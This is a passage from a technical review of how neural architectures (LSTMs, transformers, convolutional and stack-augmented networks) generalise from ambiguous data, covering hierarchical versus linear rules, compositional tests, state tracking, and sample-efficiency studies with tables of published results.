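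Position encodings may explain why the transformer and the convolutional network memorised, although Kharitonov and Chaabouni didn't test this. To write exactly 40 b's and stop, a model has to track its position in the output. The transformer and the convolutional network were given that position, so they could learn to stop at output position 41 without using the input. The LSTM wasn't, so it needed some form of counter even to fit the training example.

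The LSTM's preference also depended on the length of that example. When the example had ten a's, no LSTM learned to count. When it had 20, 7% of LSTMs without attention and 70% of those with attention did. Length also mattered in the second task. After training on the pair "10 a's → 20 b's", 95% of LSTMs without attention added ten to the length of any input, whereas after "20 a's → 40 b's", 94% doubled it. The second row therefore doesn't show that LSTMs generally prefer to multiply.

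The figures above come from models trained with strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training (here with a probability of one half) to discourage memorising. Without dropout, 68% of LSTMs with attention memorised in the counting task and 32% counted. Only 6% of ten-layer LSTMs without attention counted perfectly, compared with 100% of single-layer ones. Transformers and convolutional networks memorised at every dropout level tested, so their preference on this task is considerably more robust than the LSTM's.

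### Hierarchy, or just a tally of symbols?

The result on hierarchy attracted the most interest, because many linguists think that a preference for hierarchical rules underlies how people learn language. The four training examples were these:

- aaaabaaaa → b
- aaaaaaaaa → a
- bbbbabbbb → a
- bbbbbbbbb → b

In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, the training data fit two rules. A model could learn to output the middle symbol, which they call the hierarchical rule because the symbols on either side form nested pairs around it, or the fifth symbol, which is the linear rule. On "aabaa", the hierarchical answer is b and the linear answer is a. Every convolutional network in the main experiment followed the linear rule. No transformer did, and 69% followed the hierarchical rule perfectly. That share rose to 100% when the researchers used larger vectors to represent the symbols.

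By contrast, Michael Wilson and Robert Frank considered a wider range of candidate rules and found that transformers had no preference for hierarchy and preferred a counting strategy. They reported this at the 2023 GenBench workshop on generalisation in language processing.

The original test strings show how both results can hold. The rule "output whichever symbol occurs least often, among those present" gives the right answer on all four training examples. It also agrees with the middle-symbol rule on every test string, because each again consists of one symbol with equal runs of another symbol on both sides. A model that followed this rule would get a perfect score for hierarchy while ignoring the order of the symbols. Separating the two rules requires a string like "babab", where the middle symbol is b but the rarer symbol is a.

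A preference for tallying is also plausible given how attention works. If an attention layer gives every token equal weight, its output is the average of the value vectors, which directly contains the proportion of each symbol. This is consistent with the transformers' failure to count in the first task, because counting there meant writing an output as long as the input, while here it means comparing how often two symbols occur in a short string.

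The method can only distinguish between the rules that researchers have thought of. A model whose outputs match rule A on the test inputs where A and B differ may be following a third rule that gives the same outputs as A on those inputs. This problem is worse for realistic tasks, which have many more plausible rules.

### Which auxiliary moves to the front?

English questions provide a more natural test of hierarchy. To turn "The dogs do swim" into a question, a speaker moves "do" to the front. Two rules describe this equally well: move the main verb's auxiliary, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. They differ on a sentence like this one:

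> The dogs that don't bark do swim.

To turn "The dogs that don't bark do swim" into a question, the correct rule moves "do", the auxiliary of the main verb "swim", which gives "Do the dogs that don't bark swim?" The incorrect rule moves the first auxiliary, "don't", which belongs to the clause about barking. This gives "Don't the dogs that bark do swim?", which is ungrammatical and changes which dogs the question is about. The correct rule requires treating "the dogs that don't bark" as a unit, while the incorrect one only requires reading from left to right.

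McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained models on artificial English with a 75-word vocabulary. The last token of each input told the model either to copy the sentence or to turn it into a question. Sentences like the one above appeared in training only with the instruction to copy, so every question in the training data fitted both rules. At test time the models had to turn such sentences into questions. Most models made errors later in the sentence, so the researchers scored only the first word, which distinguishes the rules when the two auxiliaries differ.

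They tested the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates and no separate cell, and the simple recurrent network, which has no gates. They also varied the attention that linked the decoder to the encoder. Unlike location-based attention, content-based attention takes account of what is stored at each position. The table shows how often the main auxiliary came first, as a median over 100 runs.

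| | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed to learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

LSTMs consistently moved the first auxiliary. For the other two networks, the choice depended on the type of attention, which had opposite effects on the two. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their seed. The designs of GRUs and location-based attention have no obvious connection to English grammar, so it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted these results.

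McCoy and colleagues found a partial explanation for the gap between LSTMs and GRUs. A GRU squashes its state to between −1 and 1, but an LSTM's cell can grow without limit, which makes counting easier. Counting words tracks linear position, so a network that counts easily might learn the "first auxiliary" rule more readily. The researchers tested this by modifying both networks, using location-based attention throughout. Squashing the LSTM's cell raised how often it chose the main auxiliary from 5% to 43%, and removing the squashing from the GRU lowered its rate from 78% to 54%, though a gap remained between the two modified networks. This is better evidence than a comparison of two finished architectures, because the researchers changed one component in each direction and the behaviour changed as they expected.

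The ON-LSTM restricts which parts of its cell can change at the same time, which is meant to make it build an implicit tree over the sentence. It chose the main auxiliary only 5% of the time, no better than an ordinary LSTM. A model whose wiring followed the correct parse tree of each sentence did generalise hierarchically, and it was the only type to do so on a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. In "The dogs near the cat did bark", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "dogs" ("do bark"), while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "cat" ("does bark"). Labelling the sentence structure in the input was not enough to make sequential models generalise hierarchically.

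These findings seem to conflict with the weak preference for hierarchy that Kharitonov and Chaabouni found in LSTMs. They attribute the conflict to dropout, since McCoy and colleagues used a rate of only 0.1. Their data support this only in part. Without dropout, their LSTMs showed no significant preference for either rule, whereas the preference for the first auxiliary in the question task was nearly total. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Finding the middle of "aabaa" doesn't require a model to group words into phrases, and may not require hierarchy at all.

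### Longer training and a different objective

Shikhar Murty and colleagues reopened the question for transformers in 2023, reporting that they can switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training distribution. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) lists approximate scores for Murty's transformers, which put the main auxiliary first in about 34% of cases in one condition and about 92% in the overtrained one. Ordinary test accuracy wouldn't reveal this change, because the models already do well on familiar sentences before it happens.

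In a paper first released in 2024, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues emphasise the training objective. They argue that transformers learn the hierarchical rule when trained on language modelling, in which the model predicts every token of the input as well as the output, but often don't when the objective scores only the output. DuSell and Cotterell report a score of about 75% on question formation for their transformer, which was also trained for a long time.

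The language-modelling objective alone doesn't seem to be enough. DuSell and Cotterell trained an ordinary transformer as a language model and stopped when its performance on held-out data levelled off. It put the main auxiliary first 64.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over five runs. Murty's models were also language models, and they needed training beyond this plateau. The mix of sentences in the training data also affects the outcome, as a later section discusses.

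### Adding a stack

A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first one removed. Many parsing algorithms use one to keep track of unfinished phrases. In "The dogs that don't bark do swim", a parser can store "the dogs" as the start of an unfinished sentence and then put the clause "that don't bark" on top of it. When that clause ends, the parser removes it and returns to "the dogs", so the next auxiliary, "do", must belong to the main verb, "swim".

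DuSell and Cotterell asked whether giving models a stack would lead them to the hierarchical rule without any information about sentence structure. An ordinary stack makes discrete choices, which gradient-based training can't adjust. The simpler of their two designs therefore mixes the results of three actions:

$$V_t = a^{\text{push}}_t\,\mathrm{Push}(V_{t-1}, v_t) + a^{\text{none}}_t\, V_{t-1} + a^{\text{pop}}_t\,\mathrm{Pop}(V_{t-1})$$

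Here $V_t$ is the stack after token *t*, $v_t$ is the new item, and the three weights are probabilities that the network computes. The more elaborate nondeterministic stack keeps a weighted record of all possible sequences of actions, so the model can process a sentence without settling on one reading partway through. In the transformers, a stack replaced attention in one or two of the five layers. All the models had about 200,000 parameters.

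The table compares an ordinary transformer with one that has a single nondeterministic stack layer. The paired figures are the percentages of outputs that fit the hierarchical rule and the linear rule, averaged over five runs.

| Task and what was scored | Transformer | Transformer with stack |
|---|---|---|
| English questions, first word | 64.5 / 35.5 | 73.2 / 26.8 |
| English questions, whole sentence | 0.5 / 11.2 | 31.8 / 1.8 |
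| German questions, first word | 86.8 / 0.3 | 100 / 0 |
| German questions, whole sentence | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Past to present tense, main verb | 14.5 / 85.4 | 47.6 / 52.3 |
| Active to passive voice, moved noun | 52.6 / 19.6 | 61.2 / 38.3 |

The most impressive result is for whole English sentences. An ordinary transformer almost never turned an unfamiliar type of sentence into a completely correct question, and when its output fitted one of the rules, it was usually the linear one. With the stack, it got nearly a third completely right. The difference in first-word accuracy is much less certain, since the standard deviations were 25 and 15 points. For comparison, the tree-structured model of McCoy and colleagues, which received the correct parse, scored 99% on first words.

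The stack helped less elsewhere. On the tense task, it brought answers close to an even split between the two rules, but they still followed the linear rule more often. On the passive task, it increased both kinds of answer, but linear answers increased more. In German, the model with the stack always chose the right first word but almost never finished the sentence correctly. A second stack layer improved some measures and worsened others.

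LSTMs and simple recurrent networks, with or without a stack, didn't learn to form English questions reliably even on familiar sentence types, so their results are little evidence of which rule they tend to learn. DuSell and Cotterell suggest that a fixed-size state made it hard to copy the sentence into the output. The fixed-size state can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM without attention in McCoy and colleagues' experiments got 94% of familiar sentences entirely right.

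### Combining known words: the "jump" test

SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released in 2017, tests whether models combine known parts in new ways. It pairs commands such as "walk twice" with sequences of actions. In its best-known version, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs. The test requires combinations such as "jump twice". Recurrent networks did very badly, and for some years researchers cited this failure as evidence that neural networks can't generalise systematically. In 2019 Roberto Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks did much better.

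Kharitonov and Chaabouni repeated the comparison and included transformers. LSTMs and transformers got fewer than 1% of the test commands entirely right, while convolutional networks got 14% with filters of width 3 and 36% with filters of width 8. Measured by description length, LSTMs and transformers still favoured the compositional rule over memorising "jump" as a fixed output, but they could not apply the rule accurately over a whole sequence. For the transformer, the correct answers took about 7,300 nats to send and the memorised ones about 23,700. The correct answers also had the shorter description length for LSTMs.

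Their smaller composition task shows how much such results depend on vector size and the number of examples. With 16-dimensional vectors for each word, no LSTM applied "thrice" correctly to all held-out words. With 64 dimensions, 95% of LSTMs did. Transformers preferred memorising at both sizes and composition at 256 dimensions, though only 10% of runs at that size were perfect. In a version with 1,000 words, convolutional networks needed only about 20 words combined with "thrice" to learn the general rule, while LSTMs without attention needed more than 600.

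In their GenBench study, Wilson and Frank found much less consistent generalisation after correcting a confound in the original composition test. On a SCAN task, however, all the architectures combined verbs and modifiers correctly in new ways if the verb had appeared with some other modifiers in training. In the original "jump" test, the verb appears in training only in isolation, which gives a model little reason to treat it like the other verbs. The early failures are therefore weak evidence for a general inability to compose.

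### What happens when a prompt breaks one rule

In the experiments so far, models had to turn one sequence into another. Rule extrapolation, the test described earlier with prompts like "bbaab", instead checks whether a model continuing a text still follows one rule after the prompt has broken another. Mészáros and colleagues used this test on six artificial languages to compare several architectures, including the LSTM, Mamba, the transformer and the xLSTM, a 2024 extension of the LSTM with a larger, matrix-shaped memory.

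The table shows how often (%) the models followed the remaining rule, averaged over five seeds. Chance is the score of a model that picks every token at random.

| Training strings | Remaining rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
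| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Two kinds of bracket, properly nested | One kind pairs and nests | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
| a's, then b's, then c's, equally many | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired but free to cross | One kind pairs up | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

No architecture does best on every language. The transformer does best on three and about as well as the LSTM on a fourth, but it fails on both languages that require telling odd from even. On those two, it kept the number of a's even in only 39% and 16% of cases when the prompt broke no rule. It mostly hadn't learned the rule being tested, so these failures aren't really evidence about which rule it favours. Its test loss would not have revealed the problem, because it was nearly the same as the LSTM's on both languages. All the models' scores are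 also somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the largest values for rule accuracy.

Mészáros and colleagues also tracked which strings a transformer considered likely while it learned the third language. It first favoured all strings in which the a's precede the b's, and only later narrowed these down to strings with equal numbers. The researchers explain this by simplicity, arguing that the ordering rule takes a shorter program to describe. They go on to propose an ideal learner that makes the idea precise:

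$$p(x_n \mid \text{prompt}, D) = \sum_i w_i(D)\; p_i(x_n \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad w_i(D) \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D)$$

Each $p_i$ is a possible explanation of the training data *D* that specifies how to continue any prompt, and $K(p_i)$ is the length of the shortest program for it. An explanation gets a high weight $w_i$ if it is simple and fits the training data. The weights don't depend on the prompt, so a rule-breaking prompt doesn't lower the weight of an explanation that fitted all the training data. Explanations that differ only on prompts that can't occur in training fit even unlimited data equally well, so the preference for short programs still affects their relative weights however much data there is.

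This ideal learner is impossible to compute, and it has no architecture, so it can't explain why an LSTM and a transformer learn different rules. Explaining that would require knowing which rules are simple for each network, which is what these experiments are meant to measure.

### Which preferences replicate

The LSTM's tendency to count has the most independent support. The one-example experiments and the effect of squashing the LSTM's cell are evidence for it, and *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that traditional recurrent networks easily extend counting beyond their training range. Transformers' success depended on the position encoding and the form of counting, and no single modern recurrent network succeeded on all six counting tasks. But LSTMs don't do better on every task that involves counting. In experiments by Mészáros and colleagues,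 when a prompt had its a's and b's in the wrong order, transformers kept the numbers equal more often than LSTMs did (66% against 38%). The training strings there had many different lengths, so the models couldn't fit them by memorising a constant output.

The claim that transformers generally prefer hierarchical rules has not held up. Simply counting symbols could also explain the original evidence. In DuSell and Cotterell's experiments, which used similar methods for every task, the ordinary transformer chose the hierarchical rule for German questions and the linear rule for tense. Longer training can lead a transformer to the hierarchical rule on English questions, but that result depends on the training schedule as well as the architecture.

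Two results indicate that convolutional networks combine known words more readily than LSTMs and transformers do when training sets are small. Most of the evidence that convolutional networks strongly prefer linear rules comes from Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who found this preference at every size and dropout level at which the networks learned the task.

Those robustness checks also suggest why published results look so inconsistent. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that a model's preference reversed in only three of 136 combinations of task and model size. Within one task, preferences are fairly stable as models get wider or deeper, though dropout can change them. Most of the disagreements appear when researchers change the task or the list of candidate rules. An architecture's behaviour on one ambiguous task is therefore a decent guide to how a larger model will behave on that task, but a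 much worse guide to how the same model will behave on a new one.

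## Why do recurrent networks extend a step-by-step rule to longer inputs more readily than transformers?

State tracking means keeping track of a quantity's current value while reading a list of updates to it, as in the shell game described earlier. Recurrent networks usually learn to repeat one update rule at every token when the training signal allows it, while transformers usually learn to combine the tokens in some other way.

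### State tracking as a product of updates

Many state-tracking tasks amount to multiplication in a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the updates in reading order, the state after update *t* is

$$s_t = g_1 g_2 \cdots g_t = s_{t-1}\, g_t$$

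The form on the right is the step-by-step rule. But the result of a product doesn't depend on where the brackets go, so $(g_1 g_2)(g_3 g_4)$ gives the same answer as working from left to right.

The simplest example is parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Its group has two operations, "flip" for a 1 and "do nothing" for a 0. A harder example is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Start with ABCDE, swap the first and fourth objects, then move the third to the end, and the result is DBAEC. The same two operations in the opposite order give EBDAC, so order matters, unlike in parity. David Barrington showed in 1986 that many other tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as rearrangements of five objects, so researchers use this task as a stand-in for state tracking in general.

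Here is how a recurrent network can compute the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, with 0 for even and 1 for odd:

| Token | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is "odd". This string includes three of the four possible combinations of state and token, missing only a 0 when the state is 0. A network that handles all four correctly can handle a string of any length.

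A transformer that combines pairs in a tree needs two layers instead of four steps. The first layer merges (1, 0) into 1 and (1, 1) into 0, and the second merges those results into 1. Five layers are enough for strings of up to 32 bits, but a string of 40 bits needs a sixth layer to combine blocks that lie 32 tokens apart. If the training strings had at most 32 bits, training has not adjusted the sixth layer's weights to do this.

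Transformers can also compute parity by counting. An attention layer that weights all tokens equally outputs the average, 3/4, and multiplying by the length gives a count of 3. The feed-forward network then has to convert 3 to "odd". It can learn this conversion separately for each count in the training data, but those learned conversions don't cover counts that are absent from the data.

### How a shallow transformer can simulate a long computation

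*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied these alternatives for finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a rule $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$ that gives the next state $q_t$ from the previous state $q_{t-1}$ and the current token $\sigma_t$. Automata are more general than groups because they allow irreversible updates, such as "reset to zero".

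Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length *T*, that simulates an automaton with a number of layers that grows more slowly than *T*. Such a shortcut may be exactly right on every input of length *T*. Elsewhere in the field and in this report, a shortcut is a solution that works on the training distribution without implementing the intended rule.

Their first theorem is that every automaton has a shortcut with a number of layers proportional to log *T*. The construction represents each token as a function from old states to new states. For an automaton with three states, one token might send state 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Two such functions combine into another function of the same kind, so the network can merge them in a tree without knowing which state the automaton is in. The width of each layer grows with the number of states but not with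 *T*.

For a large class of automata, a transformer needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Liu and colleagues prove this using a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that these automata can be split into two kinds of component: counters that wrap around and memory cells that a token can overwrite. One layer can simulate either kind. The exceptions include the automaton that tracks five objects through any sequence of rearrangements, for which a fixed number of layers is not enough if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

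Some tasks have even shorter solutions. One is tracking a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. Once the walker has touched a wall, the current square depends only on the moves since then, so a model can find the last contact with a wall and add up the later moves instead of following every step. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for this, however long the walk or the row. In trained transformers, they found attention heads that picked out the most recent contact with the left or right wall, much as in their construction.

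These theorems concern what transformers can represent, so the researchers also tested whether training finds shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 tokens from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best model got more than 99% of held-out answers right. It can't have memorised the sequences, because training included at most a million of the astronomically many possible ones. However, these figures come from the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

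### What trained transformers compute

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned transformers to track rearrangements of objects, then compared the models' internal vectors with what different algorithms would produce.

If a model works one token at a time, each layer can settle only one more state. In a tree, the vector at token *t* after layer ℓ instead represents the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ updates:

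$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\, a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the update at token *t*. The number of tokens whose final state is already available therefore doubles with each layer. To measure this, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state from the vectors at each layer.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first update, copied internal vectors from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. If the model combines updates in a tree, information from the start of the sequence moves towards the last token in jumps that double in length, so the vector's position predicts the layer at which copying it stops affecting the answer.

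Across a range of model sizes, architectures and pretraining methods, Li and colleagues found that models used either the tree or a heuristic followed by a tree-like procedure. The heuristic is to determine whether a rearrangement consists of an even or an odd number of swaps, which a model can do in a few layers. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible results. The model then works out the rest with the tree-like procedure, which seems difficult to implement robustly, and models that used this second method sometimes did much worse on long sequences.

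The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the updates one by one. Chance heavily influenced which of the two algorithms a model learned, but the researchers could steer the outcome by first training the model on a task that encouraged or discouraged the odd-or-even heuristic. The transformer's design therefore made step-by-step simulation unlikely but did not determine which algorithm the model learned instead.

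### Where the shortcuts break

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them on strings with a different proportion of 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and the transformers did badly on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, as one would expect from a model that counts. LSTMs stayed at 100% throughout. This change in the test strings is large even though their length and tokens stay the same. Random strings of 100 bits contain 50 ones on average, and a million of them will almost certainly include none with 80 or more, so a string with 90 ones requires a count that the model never had to convert to a parity in training.

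This links the two meanings of "shortcut". Counting the 1s and then checking whether the total is odd is a correct method if the check works for every total. A model trained on only some totals learns only part of the method and fails on others. A recurrent network that stores only "odd" or "even" avoids this failure because it doesn't keep a total.

Longer inputs produced the same contrast. On parity and on a task with nested brackets, LSTMs remained perfect at lengths beyond those in training, while the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply. Unfamiliar position encodings explain part of this, because longer inputs contain positions that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that the model met all of them, and this improved accuracy without making it perfect. Removing the position encodings had a similar effect. (Theoretical reasons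 why parity is particularly hard for transformers come later.)

The failure disappeared when a transformer wrote out each state as it went and had a built-in bias towards attending to recent tokens. It then generalised perfectly to longer strings and to strings with a different proportion of 1s. With both changes, the transformer behaves like a recurrent network, because each new state depends on the state it has just written and one new token.

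### An earlier comparison across many tasks

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared architectures on 15 tasks by training 20,910 models. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks languages by the kind of memory that a machine needs to process them. The researchers applied the same ranking to tasks that turn one string into another:

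- Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states. Parity and addition modulo a fixed number belong here.
- Context-free tasks need a stack. An example is reversing a string.
- Context-sensitive tasks need a tape as long as the input, with access to any position on it. Examples are writing a string twice and adding binary numbers.

The models were trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. They included simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers with five treatments of position, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. Each score is the share of correct output tokens in the best of ten runs.

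Simple recurrent networks generalised to longer inputs on the regular tasks but not on the others. LSTMs also generalised on tasks that require a counter, which fits the earlier evidence that their cells can count. Only networks with a stack or tape generalised on the other context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Transformers fitted the ranking poorly, because they failed on most regular tasks, including parity, as well as on nearly all tasks above the regular level. More training data didn't help when a model had already fitted the training data perfectly.

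Each score is the best of ten runs, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. An architecture that fails in all ten is unlikely to learn the rule in an eleventh, but a perfect score may reflect only one successful run. Delétang and colleagues didn't let the transformers write intermediate steps, so the results don't apply to models that use chain of thought.

The results also show that the recurrent advantage is limited to tasks where a small summary of the past is enough. Reversing a string of 200 random bits requires a model to store all 200, and a repeated update rule does not help if the state has no room for them.

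### How much data does each architecture need?

The failures described so far occurred on inputs outside the training distribution. Training on every input length the model will be used on might prevent them. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how much data this would take.

In their main task, the model reads a list of whole numbers and computes the sum modulo *m*, which is the remainder after division by *m*. With *m* = 2, this is parity. The researchers varied *m* from 2 to 100 and the maximum length from 5 to 30, and they repeated part of the study with rearrangements of five objects. They compared three supervision formats, which differ in how many intermediate results the model has to produce and when. For the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with *m* = 5, the formats are:

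| Format | Target output |
|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 0, the final answer only |
| Chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, written after the whole input |
| Aligned chain of thought | The same five sums, each produced as the model reads the corresponding number |

The models were a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM, and a linear recurrent network whose full transition matrix depends on the token ("dense" below). For each combination of settings, the researchers searched for the minimal sample size, *N*\*, the smallest number of training examples with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each) learns the task. A run learns the task if its loss on held-out examples is at most 0.0001. These examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't test extrapolation.

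These are the values for *m* = 5 when lengths vary evenly from 2 to 20:

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense linear recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | Not learned | Not learned | About 1,000 |
| Chain of thought | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| Aligned chain of thought | 2,000,000 | 80 | 10 |

The transformer needed more than 1,000 times as much data with aligned steps as with ordinary chain of thought. (Ebrahimi and colleagues describe this as a difference of one order of magnitude, but by their own figures it is three.) The LSTM needed about 850 times as much data with chain of thought as with aligned steps. The same intermediate sums can therefore help or hinder a model, depending on whether it produces them while reading the input or afterwards.

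With chain of thought, a transformer can attend to the sum it has just written and to the next number, so each step is a single addition. In the aligned format, it never receives its own answers as input, so it has to compute the sum of all 20 numbers within its six layers, as in the experiments on shortcuts.

A recurrent network, by contrast, struggles with the chain-of-thought format. In the aligned format, its state needs to hold only the current sum, which has five possible values. In the chain-of-thought format, it must read the whole input before it writes the list of sums. Because that list determines every number in the input, the state after 20 numbers must distinguish 5^20 possible inputs, or about 95 trillion. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the failure to this recall bottleneck rather than to a difficulty with state tracking.

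Outcome supervision is the hardest test because the model has to learn the intermediate steps without being shown them. On parity with strings of two to ten bits, the transformer needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings, while the LSTM needed 21. With strings of up to 20 bits, the transformer never learned the task, while the LSTM needed 64 examples. Liu and colleagues had found similarly that as they hid more of the intermediate states during training, transformers could fail to find a good solution, but LSTMs still found one.

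Another condition in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study presents the examples in order of length, using up the shorter strings before moving to longer ones. With *m* = 20 and sums of up to five numbers, there are 400 strings of two numbers, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four, or 168,400 in total. The transformer with chain of thought needed about 168,600 examples, apparently all of these strings and some of length five, so in this case it didn't extend the rule by even one step. The LSTM with aligned steps needed about 2,700, so it can't have seen any string longer than three.

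### Do different lengths share what a model learns?

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute these results to an "induction bias", by analogy with proof by induction, in which each case follows from the one before. A recurrent network keeps only its current state, so it must apply each update as it arrives, whereas a transformer can recompute the answer from the whole input at every token. A model that repeats the same update rule at every step also learns something about long strings from short examples.

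To measure this, they compared the cost of training a separate model for each length with the cost of training one model for all lengths. The ratio is the sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N^*_n}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}$$

where $N^*_n$ is the minimal sample size for strings of length *n* alone and $N^*_{\text{joint}}$ is the minimal sample size for all lengths from 2 to *L* together. A value well above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. A value near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means that separate training would take less data.

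Take the transformer with chain of thought, *m* = 5 and lengths up to 10. A separate model needed 33 examples for strings of exactly five numbers and 30 for strings of exactly ten. If all nine lengths cost about 32 examples each, the separate models need 288 in total. The joint model needed about 1,100, so

$$\kappa \approx \frac{9 \times 32}{1{,}100} \approx 0.26$$

This is close to the published figure of 0.28, which is based on measurements at every length and a slightly different criterion for success (perfect accuracy on held-out examples). The joint model saw about 120 examples of each length, nearly four times as many as a model trained only on that length would need.

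The table gives the published values for lengths up to 10. In each cell, the first number is for addition modulo 5 and the second is for rearrangements of five objects.

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense linear recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 0.82 / 1.34 | 21.09 / 298.38 | 35.13 / 42.97 |
| Chain of thought | 0.28 / 0.33 | 1.03 / 0.96 | 1.11 / 0.83 |
| Aligned chain of thought | 1.12 / 0.78 | 4.10 / 4.55 | 9.83 / 8.76 |

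The pattern is nearly the same for both tasks, even though the order of the updates matters in only one. Recurrent networks share much of what they learn across lengths in the two formats that suit them. Transformers share little or nothing in any format, including chain of thought, where they need the least data.

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret values well below 1 as interference, with solutions for different lengths competing for the model's capacity. But κ can fall below 1 without interference. Suppose one length needs 900 examples and eight others need 100 each, for a total of 1,700. An even mixture must contain 8,100 examples before the hardest length gets its 900, so κ is about 0.21 even if the solutions are independent. Uneven data requirements probably don't explain the 0.28, since lengths 5 and 10 need almost the same amount of data. They could matter for the transformer's other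 two formats, where longer strings need far more data than short ones. The 0.82 for outcome supervision needs additional caution, because in the main experiments the transformer didn't learn sums of up to ten numbers in that format.

The results aren't specific to one transformer design. The main model follows GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but variants based on the more recent Llama 3 and Pythia designs gave similar sharing factors.

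### From sharing to longer inputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested all the models on strings twice as long as the longest in training. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transformer scored at most 0.04 in all 324 combinations of format, modulus, maximum length and length distribution. With aligned steps and evenly mixed lengths, the LSTM scored at least 0.98 for every modulus and length.

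Recurrence alone, however, wasn't enough for the LSTM to extend the rule to longer inputs. With chain of thought, it never scored above 0.18 and was usually at chance. With outcome supervision, the result depended on the training lengths. An LSTM trained only on 30-bit strings learned parity at that length from about 300 examples but scored 0 on strings of 60. When trained on a mixture of lengths up to 20, an LSTM scored a perfect 1 on strings of 40. A single answer after 30 bits constrains the intermediate states much less than answers at many different lengths do.

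The combinations of architecture and format that extended to longer strings were those with a high sharing factor κ. This is a correlation across a small number of combinations, and a third factor could explain it, since a format that lets a model learn a reusable update would raise both κ and performance on longer strings. Still, κ could be a useful warning sign because measuring it requires no inputs longer than those in training, although each value of *N*\* takes many training runs.

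The sharing factor is better evidence that the transformer learned no reusable step than its complete failure at double length. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for positions beyond the training range were never trained. The sharing factor avoids this problem because the experiments that measure it use only positions that also occur in training. Liu and colleagues' transformers extended perfectly to longer inputs when they wrote out each state and had a preference for recent tokens, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers wrote out the same kind of information without that preference and failed. Chain of thought therefore makes a step-by-step rule available to a transformer, but the model also needs a way to find the right number at each step when inputs are longer than those in training.

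All of these tasks are synthetic, with exact rules, few symbols and no irrelevant text. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the same weakness may cause trouble for agents that operate software over many steps and for language models with very long inputs, but they didn't test either. Their models started from random weights and had at most six layers, so the sample sizes don't apply to a large pretrained model. Li and colleagues found the same two algorithms in transformers with and without pretraining, which is some evidence that the mechanism does apply.

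## Do state-space models and other linear recurrent networks keep that advantage?

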